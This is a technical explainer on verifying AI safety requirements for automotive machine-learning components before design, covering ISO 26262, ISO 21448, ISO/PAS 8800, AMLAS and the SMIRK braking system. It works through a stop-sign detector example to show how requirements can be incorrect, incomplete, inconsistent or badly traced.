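# Verifying AI safety requirements for correctness, completeness and consistency before design begins

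## What is checked, against what, and at which point

An AI safety requirement states what an AI component must or must not do for the system around it to be acceptably safe. For example, the component might be a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, and the surrounding system, which standards writers call the encompassing system, might be a car's driving function. Engineers write these requirements before they design or train the component. In requirements verification, they then check whether a component that met every requirement would make the system safe. The most detailed public practice is for road vehicles, because three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together cover how to derive requirements for a trained model from hazards on the road.

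Suppose a self-driving car travels through town at up to 50 km/h and relies on a camera component to detect stop signs. The component is required to report every sign by the time the car is 30 metres from the line. Requirements verification checks only whether this is the right requirement. A later check is whether a proposed design, with its camera resolution and network, can meet it. Once the component exists, testers can drive it past several thousand signs and count the misses. The component may pass that test perfectly while the car still rolls through the junction, because 30 metres was too short a distance to stop in. The test cannot expose this mistake because it measures only whether the component reports signs by the 30-metre point.

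### From a hazard to a demand on the component

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, first appeared in 2011 and is now in its 2018 edition. It covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024) traces these malfunctions to random hardware faults and systematic defects, which are mistakes people made during development. Ward also describes the standard as a framework for what engineers must do and "not necessarily the 'how'", and complains that some companies treat it as a checklist.

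Engineers start by supposing that a function has failed and asking what the vehicle would do. *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems* (Frese, Hatebur and Aryus) describes a procedure from Ford that prompts this search with guide words such as "no", "unintended", "late" and "inverted". The team then rates each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), for exposure, which is how often the dangerous situation arises (E1 to E4), and for controllability, which is how hard it would be for people to avert the harm (C0 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D. The lowest results are instead labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality procedures suffice. In the table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan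 and colleagues, 2026), the result depends only on the sum of the three ratings when none is zero. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

The engineers derive a safety goal from each rated hazard. This goal is the top-level safety requirement and contains no technical detail. They then derive functional safety requirements, which specify what the system must do to meet the goal. From these they derive technical safety requirements, which specify what each part must do, how fast and how reliably. *A Structured Validation and Verification Method for Automotive Systems*, by Beckers, Côté and colleagues, gives such a chain for an electronic steering column lock. The table shows it beside an invented chain for the stop-sign camera.

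| Level | Steering-column lock (Beckers and colleagues) | Stop-sign camera (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The column locks while the car is moving | The car enters a junction without stopping |
| Safety goal | Prevent locking while the vehicle moves | Stop at the line wherever a stop sign applies |
| Functional safety requirement | Lock only if the speed information is valid and below a permitted speed; detect invalid information | Detect each sign early enough to stop with ordinary braking |
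| Technical safety requirements | The speed sensor module sends the speed every 20 milliseconds, protected by a checksum | The camera component reports each sign at least 40 metres before the line; the brakes act within 0.5 seconds and slow the car at 3 m/s² |
| Requirements inside the component | Hardware and software requirements, which the supplier derives | Limits on missed signs, across stated light and weather |

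The 40 metres come from the car's stopping distance at 50 km/h. The car covers 6.9 metres in the half second before the brakes act and another 32.2 metres while braking at 3 m/s², for a total of 39.1 metres.

The technical safety concept is the document that contains the technical safety requirements, the architecture meant to fulfil them, and the reasons they suffice. A requirement that it assigns to the AI component, such as the one for the 40-metre report, is an allocated safety requirement. The AI safety requirements refine this into measurable demands. A performance requirement limits the component's errors, for example to one missed sign in a set number of approaches. A robustness requirement demands that performance hold across a range of conditions, such as rain and low sun.

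Frese and colleagues add counting rules for the upper levels. Every hazard with an ASIL needs at least one safety goal, and every safety goal needs at least one functional safety requirement. Assumptions from the hazard analysis, such as what the driver will do in an emergency, also become functional safety requirements, so that somebody has to confirm them later. These rules catch missing links but not incorrect ones.

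### Harm without a fault

A camera component can miss a stop sign because the sun is low or the sign is faded, even when every chip and every line of code works as intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written for such cases, which ISO 26262 does not cover. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that it covers limits in technical ability, such as a sensor's range, and insufficiencies in the specification, wherever some condition on the road can turn either into hazardous behaviour. The inclusion of specification insufficiencies is important here because it makes a gap in the requirements a cause of harm in its own right.

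ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different requirements for the same part. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, they rate its unintended activation S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, with a result of QM, meaning no ASIL (by the sum rule, this requires an exposure of E2 or lower). But even when nothing is broken, the perception software may wrongly classify a road as suitable, so that the driver lets go where the car needs steering. For a hazard with the same ratings, ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. A team that collects requirements only for parts with an ASIL would therefore have none for this feature.

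ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 for AI systems that work as built but not well enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued by ISO ahead of a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level and applies once safety requirements have been assigned to an AI element, whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism for something else. ISO 21448 is about systems that must understand their surroundings, so an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

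The specification does not say how good a component has to be. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the product or the process. Each project has to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone checking a requirement therefore cannot look up the permissible rate of missed stop signs in an official table. That rate has to follow from the documents above the requirement.

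All three documents are current in December 2026, but two of them are due to be replaced. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), the draft with the rules for managing safety requirements and for verification, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October, so voting runs into January 2027. The hardware part went to ballot the same day, according to ISO (2026). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2026), the draft with the rules on the technical safety concept, was still listed in the catalogue in August as a working draft, with its comment period closed since March. In January 2024 Ward expected the new edition in the last quarter of 2027, "subject to change", and the ballot does not rule that out.

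The successor to ISO/PAS 8800 is further off. ISO marked the 2024 text for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it as a PAS. On 7 October it instead registered the first two parts of a full International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define the vocabulary and concepts for the series, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set out the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning. Work on two companion reports began in June. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) will cover worked applications, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) will cover measurement.

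### Correct, complete, consistent

A requirement is correct if meeting it does what the requirement above it needs, under the stated assumptions. The 30-metre version of the stop-sign requirement is incorrect because the car cannot stop in time. It has 23.1 metres left after the half-second delay and, braking at 3 m/s², is still doing about 27 km/h when it reaches the line. Correctness depends on the assumptions, so a reviewer cannot judge it from the requirement's text alone. If the technical safety concept allowed braking at 4.2 m/s², the car would stop in time and the same requirement would be correct.

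A set of requirements is complete if it covers every hazard contribution, operating condition and assumption that matters for safety. Suppose the camera component is required only to report stop signs at 40 metres, with a very low rate of missed signs, in all the light and weather the car may meet. A component that reports a stop sign in every image would satisfy these requirements, but it would also make the car brake on open road and risk a collision from behind. The set lacks a limit on false reports, though its existing requirements need no correction. A set can also omit part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. If that domain includes night driving and the requirements cover only daylight, a component that misses every sign after dark could still satisfy them.

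Requirements are consistent if a component can meet all of them together and if they use the same terms, units and assumptions. To reduce false reports, an engineer might add a requirement that the component report only signs at least 25 pixels wide in the image. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide spans 19 pixels at 40 metres and reaches 25 only at 30 metres. If the sign stands at the line, the component cannot meet both this requirement and the 40-metre rule. Finding this conflict requires knowing the camera's focal length and the sign's width, which are not in either requirement. Differences in wording also cause problems, as when distance is measured from the bumper to the line in one requirement and from the camera to the sign in another.

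Realisability is closely related to consistency. Requirements are realisable if some component could meet them for every input its environment may produce. If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 25 metres away, no camera component can report it at 40 metres, even if the requirements are consistent with one another.

### Verification here, validation there

Some industries call this check verification, and others call it validation. ISO 26262 calls it verification, which makes sense within its scheme because each requirement is derived from a higher-level one and is checked against it as a specification. The standard reserves "safety validation" for the end of system development, after integration and testing, when engineers confirm on the vehicle that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them.

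Civil aviation distinguishes verification from validation differently. Its main guideline for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754 from the engineering society SAE International, uses "validation" for establishing that requirements are correct and complete, and "verification" for establishing that the implementation meets them. In AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, developers also "validate" their machine-learning safety requirements. An aviation engineer who reads "requirements verified" in a car maker's file could therefore conclude that someone has tested the component when they have only reviewed a document.

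ISO 26262 also uses its own terms inconsistently. Beckers and colleagues, writing about the 2011 edition, point out that it prescribes "verification" of the hazard analysis, although by the standard's own definitions this activity is closer to validation. One would expect the mismatch here, since there is no higher-level requirement to verify the hazard analysis against. Their paper drops the distinction and uses "verification" throughout. Readers who move between industries do better to ignore the label and ask what was compared with what.

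### Whose design has not begun

"Design" in "before design begins" means the design of the AI component. The chapters of ISO/PAS 8800 reflect this by covering the derivation of AI safety requirements first, then the choice of AI technology and architecture, and then the data.

Much of the encompassing system already exists by then, at least on paper, because technical safety requirements assign tasks to its parts. According to Frese and colleagues, engineers need the system design in order to specify these requirements, and the requirements in turn change the design. All the stop-sign checks above relied on details of the system, namely the braking rate, the delay and the camera's focal length.

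The architecture also determines how much responsibility for safety the AI component carries. In an example from Skoglund and colleagues, a neural network estimates a battery's remaining charge. A simple monitor without AI checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which the battery overheats uncontrollably. The network needs safety requirements of its own only because the monitor cannot catch every failure. An estimate that sticks at a plausible value, or drifts by a constant amount, may not trigger the monitor. Anyone who checks the network's requirements therefore has to know exactly which failures the monitor catches.

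When a component cannot meet a requirement, the remedy may also lie outside the component. Skoglund and colleagues list narrower operating conditions, a second kind of sensor, and redundancy as remedies. They also expect requirements to be passed back up to the system's safety concept during development. How firmly requirements can be fixed this early is disputed.

### Training data as part of the specification

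In conventional software, engineers refine each requirement into smaller ones. "Report the speed" becomes a message format, a time limit and a range check, and a programmer turns each of these into code that a colleague can check against the requirement. Engineers cannot refine the requirements for a stop-sign detector this far, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a stop sign in fog, at an angle or half behind a branch. Developers instead collect labelled images, which replace the lower levels of the specification, and use them to train the detector to recognize those patterns.

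This makes the few sentences that people do write more important. Skoglund and colleagues say that existing standards handle two properties of learned components poorly. The components' behaviour depends on how good and representative the training data are, and the trained model is largely opaque, so engineers can neither inspect it nor use formal methods to determine whether it fulfils its safety requirements. The claim about formal methods is a little too strong, since researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, including some for aircraft collision avoidance. For the camera component, though, a proof would need a formula for "this image contains a stop sign", and engineers used a learned component because they had no such formula.

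In ordinary software, a case missing from the requirements can still be noticed later, because a programmer has to decide how the code handles it and a reviewer may ask about it. A learned component produces an output for that case without anyone having decided what the output should be. If the requirements never mention the hand-held stop signs that road workers use, the data team has no reason to collect pictures of them, and the test team, working from the same requirements, has no reason to test for them.

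The requirements therefore give error rates and ranges of conditions where a conventional specification would have had rules. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate passages on refining the definition of the input space (the range of inputs the component may receive), restricting insufficient outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds, and it treats dataset requirements as a task of their own. A checker has to examine the error rates and the ranges, and decide whether each range is specific enough to show which images to collect.

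## Tracing an AI safety requirement back to the technical safety concept

To judge whether a limit such as "one missed sign in a hundred" is too strict or too lax, a checker needs the higher-level requirement it came from and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers record this connection as a trace link. The simplest link is a pair of identifiers, one for the source and one for the item derived from it. A more useful link also records why the derived item is enough to satisfy the source, and the assumptions behind that reasoning.

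For example, the requirement that the camera component report each stop sign at least 40 metres before the line comes from the requirement to detect signs early enough to stop with ordinary braking. The justification is the stopping distance of 39.1 metres, and the assumptions are the car's speed, its braking rate and the half-second delay. If the brake supplier later reports a delay of 0.7 seconds, the stopping distance grows to 41.9 metres and the requirement is no longer correct. If the link lists the delay as an assumption, an engineer will know to reopen the requirement, whereas a link with only the two requirements' identifiers would not show that the change affects it.

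In the Ford procedure, Frese and colleagues give each functional safety requirement an identifier, a reference to its safety goal, a statement of its purpose and criteria for accepting the evidence. They diagram the reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical notation for safety arguments. In one example, an actuator's behaviour depends on the vehicle's speed, and the engineers take the speed from two independent sources, the anti-lock brakes and a radar. The diagram has a box for why each source is appropriate and another for why the two together are sufficient.

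### Reading the links in both directions

A trace matrix collects the links in one table. Engineers who trace each requirement up to its source may find one that has none. That requirement may be unnecessary, or it may reflect a hazard that one engineer knew about but nobody added to the technical safety concept. Engineers who trace downwards may find an allocated safety requirement with nothing derived from it, which leaves the AI developers without a target for it and the testers with nothing to test.

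Automotive SPICE, a model for assessing how car suppliers develop their products, calls for two-way links between machine-learning requirements and the software requirements or architecture above them. The German car industry's association covers machine learning in its guidelines for assessors (VDA, 2026). NASA's *SWE-052* also calls for links between software requirements and system hazards, so that anyone who wants to delete a requirement can see which hazard it controls.

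Published requirements often lack this information. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for the software that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. They explain in the text where each one comes from, but their final list contains only numbers and descriptions. One of the nine makes the car slow to 10 km/h if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. An engineer who wanted to relax this rule would have to read the derivation to learn that it catches gradual sensor misalignment, which the ten-minute calibration checks may miss. By contrast, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, publish a trace table for a lane-centring function, with a reference to a justification for every link.

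### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a link

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's conditions and applies them to a worked example. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the report for BSI, the British standards body.

Under these conditions, each refined AI safety requirement must trace to one of two kinds of source. The first is an allocated safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario. The second is a possible cause of insufficient performance, or a condition that triggers it. A requirement about low sun might have no parent in the technical safety concept because engineers found the problem only when they studied how the camera behaves in glare. A checker who accepted only links to the technical safety concept would wrongly report this requirement as an orphan.

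The developers must also justify the refined requirements as a reasonable way to achieve the allocated ones, or to prevent or mitigate the insufficient performance. Under the specification, dataset requirements must also trace to AI safety requirements.

If the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of the input space, its developers must tell the team responsible for the encompassing system. According to Skoglund and colleagues, a system may fall short because suitable data is hard to find, the model does not generalise to new operating conditions, or the evidence is too weak to show compliance.

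### The stop-sign chain

Hawkins's example is a self-driving vehicle that recognises traffic signs. A camera supplies images, and a pre-processing step can reject those that are too dark or noisy. The machine-learning component draws a labelled box around each object it finds. An object database combines these results over time and with information from other channels. A decision component uses the database to control the vehicle.

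A vehicle-level safety analysis sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the vehicle is expected to encounter in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives neither figure. If, for example, the vehicle encountered 200 signs in 1,000 miles and could miss one of them, the permitted probability would be 0.5%.

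The component processes one frame at a time, and each sign appears in many frames. To turn a limit per sign into a limit per frame, the engineers need to know the frame rate and how many detections the decision component needs before it acts. They also need the distance at which the vehicle must have detected the sign, which depends on its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. Hawkins names these inputs and states the resulting requirements but doesn't show the calculation.

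| Requirement | Content | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres | Permitted misses per 1,000 miles; stopping distance |
| SR2 | Limit false detections of stop signs, with a figure of 99% per frame | A needless stop may cause a rear-end collision |
| SR3 | Detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | The vehicle may obey a sign meant for another road |
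| MLR1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign | SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 across listed ranges of weather, lighting and sign condition | MLR1; operational design domain |
| DR1 | Use images representative of those from the vehicle's camera | MLR1 and MLR2; vehicle design |
| DR2 | Include only road signs found on UK roads | MLR1 and MLR2; operational design domain |
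| DR3 | Draw each labelling box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | MLR1 and MLR2; accurate labels |
| DR4 | Include equally many samples of every sign in the UK regulations | MLR1 and MLR2; rare signs |
| DR5 | Include every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | MLR2 |

SR1 to SR3 are the allocated safety requirements, MLR1 and MLR2 are the AI safety requirements refined from them, and DR1 to DR5 are the dataset requirements. Every row has a source and every allocated requirement links to a lower-level requirement, so a search for missing links would find none. UL's *Automotive Spice Pocket Guide* (2024) separates traceability from consistency for this reason. The Automotive SPICE text in Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.1 Machine Learning Requirements Analysis* notes that links alone do not make the linked information consistent. A checker can test a link by looking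 for a component that satisfies the lower requirement but violates the upper one.

### One frame in twenty or one sign in twenty

SR1 allows the component to miss a sign in 5% of frames. Whether this is safe depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose, for example, that the vehicle approaches at 20 m/s (72 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s² and receives ten frames a second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it travels for two seconds and receives 20 frames between the 80-metre point and the last point at which it can start braking.

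If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all 20 frames is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Even if the decision component waits for ten detections before it acts, it will get too few for only about one sign in two billion.

If the misses are fully correlated, the component either detects a given sign in every frame or never detects it. For example, it might miss every badly faded sign. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the component can miss 5% of signs entirely and still satisfy SR1. With 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the vehicle would run ten of them, while the limit in the earlier illustration was one.

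The proportion of missed signs could be even higher on the road, because a vehicle that sees a sign brakes and spends longer near it. That vehicle receives 20 frames before braking and 40 while braking, whereas a vehicle that misses the sign drives the same 80 metres in 40 frames. Missed signs therefore contribute fewer frames to the total, and the component could miss about 7% of signs while still detecting signs in 95% of frames.

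Real detectors fall between these extremes, but their misses are likely to be substantially correlated, because successive frames show the same object in nearly the same surroundings, and whatever made it hard to recognise in one frame is usually still there in the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a laser-based detector that lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was distant and black, and then found it again. If each miss had an independent probability of 5%, a tracking program that had put the probability of the car being there at 99.9% would lower it to 11% after the three misses. If misses tended to persist, the figure would be 87.5%. Assuming independence can therefore also cause errors in the software that is supposed to compensate for missed frames.

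Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated the risk for a detector much like the one SR1 describes. The detector ran at ten frames a second and missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. Their simulated vehicle would hit a stopped car only if the detector missed it in at least 14 frames of an approach lasting at most 55. They raised the miss rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and treated the misses as independent, which gave a probability of about 1 in 87,000 per approach in uncrowded scenes. They say the independence assumption suits only typical cars, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If every miss were of this kind, the probability would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times higher. The problem is still current. *TRIM* (2026) describes detectors that otherwise appear reliable but miss a pedestrian or cyclist entirely,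 without warning the software that plans the vehicle's path.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defends the independence assumption for a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs during taxiing. The system must miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. It confirms a sign if it detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, and Pai allows the detector to miss a sign in up to 10% of images. At that rate, the system would fail to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000 if misses were independent, which meets the target, but 1 in 10 if they were fully correlated, which is 500 times the target. Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers may assume independence to set the requirements as long as they do not assume it again to verify the finished system.

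This defence depends on Pai's requirements keeping the limit per taxi operation as a requirement on the whole machine-learning component, alongside the limit per image. Testers must check both with realistic image sequences. A detector with correlated misses would pass the per-image test but fail the per-operation test. In Hawkins's chain, the limit per sign stays in the analysis above SR1, and the component has only the limit per frame. A requirement such as "detect at least 99.5% of stop signs in ten or more of the frames between 80 and 40 metres" would give the component a limit per sign. Shahbeigi and colleagues likewise give each component requirement a field for the number of inputs it covers, because isolated errors may be tolerable where sustained ones are not. A simulation with injected errors can show which patterns of misses a particular vehicle tolerates.

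SR1 also does not define when a detection occurs. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) distinguishes the moment the sensor records an object from the moment the result reaches the software that controls the vehicle. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 4 metres during a processing delay of 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the distance available before braking must start.

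### Two readings of the limit on false signs

Under SR2, when there is no stop sign on the vehicle's path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The 99% may describe how often the component must not detect a sign, so that false detections could occur in fewer than 1% of such frames. Or it may describe the detections that SR2 forbids, so that the component would violate SR2 only if it reported a non-existent sign with a probability above 99%. A component that reported a non-existent sign with a probability of 98% in every frame would then comply.

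Hawkins almost certainly means the stricter reading, since the other would be useless as a safety requirement. But a supplier or a test engineer may have only the sentence to work from. Rewording it as "In frames without a stop sign on the planned path, the component shall report one in fewer than 1% of frames" would remove the doubt.

Even then, the effect of false detections depends on whether they are correlated. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving without stop signs produces 36,000 frames, so a 1% error rate gives 360 false detections. The object database can probably discard them if they are scattered. But if they come in runs of 20, because an advertising board looks like a stop sign throughout the approach, the vehicle could register 18 nonexistent signs an hour. To judge whether this is acceptable, a checker would need to know how many needless stops are permitted. Hawkins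 says that SR2 needs an analysis of the vehicle and its surroundings, but does not name such a limit as the requirement's source.

### Three requirements become one score

MLR1 replaces the three allocated requirements with a single number, mean average precision. To calculate it, testers compare the component's boxes with boxes people drew around the real signs. They measure how well two boxes match by their "intersection over union", which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If this exceeds a chosen value, often 0.5, the detection counts as correct.

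Testers also use the matches to calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of the component's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. The component gives each detection a confidence score, and the system ignores detections that score below a cut-off chosen by engineers. A lower cut-off finds more signs but usually produces more false detections. To summarise this trade-off, testers vary the cut-off, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, which is called average precision. A perfect detector scores 1. *EPSM* (2025) explains that average precision applies to one class of object, and that mean average precision is its mean over all classes. *EPSM* also criticises both measures for neglecting safety-relevant information such as an object's speed.

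The word "mean" is ambiguous in MLR1, which concerns only stop signs. If the mean covers that class alone, it is the average precision for stop signs. But Hawkins's dataset has 43 classes of sign, and a tester might average over all of them. A component could then score 0.92 on the other 42 classes and 0.06 on stop signs and still reach a mean of 0.90.

Suppose the score refers only to stop signs. A component that finds 90% of the signs in the test images with no false detections, and misses the rest at every cut-off, has an average precision of 0.90. It satisfies MLR1 but misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows. MLR1 also doesn't set a cut-off, so engineers could choose a high one to avoid false detections and miss far more signs in use than they would expect from the score.

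SR2 can fail as well. A test might use 1,000 images that each contain a stop sign and 1,000 that contain none. If the component finds 950 of the signs and reports 20 that do not exist, all in images without a sign and all with lower confidence than the real ones, its average precision is 0.95. But it has reported a sign in 2% of the images without one, twice the limit under the strict reading of SR2. These errors would not have appeared if every test image had contained a stop sign.

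According to Hawkins, using a composite score requires understanding how it reflects the separate measures. To validate MLR1, the developers must justify that the chosen threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. For position, Hawkins asks them to calculate distances from the video images and show that an overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates the 1.2-metre limit in SR3.

This last check would show only that MLR1 is no stricter than SR3 requires. For safety, the developers need to show the converse, that any position error above 1.2 metres makes the overlap poor enough to violate MLR1.

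This is unlikely to hold for distant signs. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide spans 9.4 pixels at 80 metres. If the component draws its box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the intersection over union is still 0.82, so the detection counts as correct under the usual cut-off of 0.5. But a vehicle that estimates distance from the size of the box will place the sign at 72.3 metres, which is 7.7 metres too close. A vehicle that took its distances from a map or a laser scanner might avoid the error, but the link would have to include that assumption. It would be simpler to give the component separate limits for missed signs, false signs and position, all measured at the cut-off the vehicle will use.

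### Down into the data and back up again

The same test works on the dataset requirements. DR3 requires labelling boxes to contain the whole sign, but a box twice the necessary size would too. A component trained on such boxes would learn to draw them too large, which affects whether it meets the position limit in SR3. DR3 therefore also needs an upper limit on box size.

Hawkins's dataset consists of about 52,000 images from German roads. To meet DR2, the team removed images of signs that do not apply in the UK, but this did not add the British signs that German roads lack. DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations, which define far more than 43. Hawkins reports that the team balanced the data by merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and using fewer speed-limit signs. This balances only the classes in the dataset, which is less than DR4 requires. The difference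 hardly matters for stop signs, because the German and British ones look much alike, but it could matter for a sign that exists only in Britain.

Tracing the tests back to the requirements reveals a criterion with no source. In the verification stage, Hawkins says that the trained component must be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, and presents this as part of satisfying MLR2. But MLR2 contains no comparison with human drivers. If the comparison is necessary for safety, it belongs in the requirements, together with a figure for how well human drivers perform, so that the data team knows about it before collecting images.

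The fog tests also show how a component's shortfall might require a change to the technical safety concept. The chosen model kept its mean average precision at 0.90 or above up to a level of 0.5 on a scale of artificial haze. MLR2 covers fog up to "high", but Hawkins does not say where "high" falls on that scale. If it lies above 0.5, the component meets its requirement for only part of the input space, and its developers must report this. Hawkins suggests, as one possible response, allowing the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Some part of the vehicle would then have to recognise thicker fog and bring the vehicle to a safe state. The technical safety concept would need a requirement for that, and the link to MLR2 would have to list it as an assumption.

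## Reviews and inspections of the requirements

Anyone who reads slowly through Hawkins's traffic-sign requirements with a calculator can find most of their faults. Engineers organise this kind of reading mainly as walkthroughs or inspections. In a walkthrough, the author explains the requirements step by step to colleagues, who ask questions and raise problems. An inspection follows a fixed procedure in which reviewers first read the document alone, usually with a checklist, and then compare their findings at a moderated meeting. Somebody later confirms that the author has dealt with each finding.

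The difference matters for a requirement like SR2, whose limit of 99% is ambiguous. In a walkthrough, the author would explain what the limit means, and colleagues might not notice that the sentence can be read another way. An inspector who reads it alone has to interpret it from the text, as the supplier will.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 grades four methods of verifying safety requirements by integrity level:

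| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | + | + | + |

According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means the standard makes no recommendation for or against the method. A team working at ASIL D may therefore hold a walkthrough, but should not rely on it alone. Semi-formal verification uses notations such as state diagrams or executable models, while formal verification uses mathematical proof.

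Requirements need human reviewers even when formal tools are used. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a process for software written in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification. In this process, a tool checks whether the formally stated requirements are consistent, but people check every requirement for correctness and completeness.

Reviewing the requirements is especially important for neural networks because engineers have fewer ways to review what comes later. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed which of the standard's software methods still apply when engineers cannot interpret the implementation. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged over the four levels. If a specification exists, 97% of the testing methods by weight still apply, but only 26%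 of the verification methods do.

### Expert review in AMLAS

The second of the six stages of AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which developers start from the safety requirements allocated to the component, descriptions of the system and its operating environment, and a template for the safety argument. In the earlier version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developers also had to consider the system and environment, but the only listed inputs were the allocated requirements and the template. Listing the two descriptions helps reviewers, who cannot judge whether a required detection distance is long enough without knowing how the vehicle brakes.

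In this stage, developers first translate the allocated requirements into machine-learning safety requirements, which must cover performance and robustness. They then "validate" these against the allocated requirements, which is the same as requirements verification. Finally, they fill in the template to argue that the requirements are adequate.

The two usual methods for the second activity are expert review and simulation. In an expert review, people who know the field read all the documentation and judge whether a component that met the requirements would let the system operate safely. In a simulation, developers build a simulated system that meets the requirements and watch what happens in a set of scenarios.

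The 2021 guidance also requires developers to record the assumptions they discover while refining the requirements, and to report new failure modes to the people doing the system-level safety analysis. Neither version specifies how many experts should take part in a review, how independent they should be, or how they can tell when they have done enough.

Paterson and colleagues use the same traffic-sign vehicle as Hawkins. Their version of SR2 states clearly that the probability of reporting a non-existent stop sign "shall be less than 1% in each frame". But they keep the mean average precision of 0.90, which a component can achieve while missing twice as many frames as SR1 allows, and the position check that runs in the wrong direction for safety. Six specialists wrote the article and a journal accepted it, so these numerical problems are evidently harder to notice than an ambiguous sentence.

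### SMIRK and its requirements

The fullest public account of an inspection of AI safety requirements comes from SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues developed SMIRK with several Swedish companies and applied AMLAS to it, as they report in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The system runs only in a simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for it, leaves compliance with ISO 26262 out of scope, assuming that the surrounding development complies.

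SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep moving as they are. If that time is below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then checks any detection in two ways. The first is an anomaly detector, a second network trained to reproduce familiar images. This network reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike the training data. The second is a set of rules that rejects physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

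The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on rural single-lane roads, in clear daylight and without other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian at a time, who moves at less than 15 km/h.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. The requirements, with shortened labels, are as follows.

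| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SAF-1 | Start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| ML-1 | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below 4 seconds |
| ML-2 | Reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data |
| PER-1 | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% |
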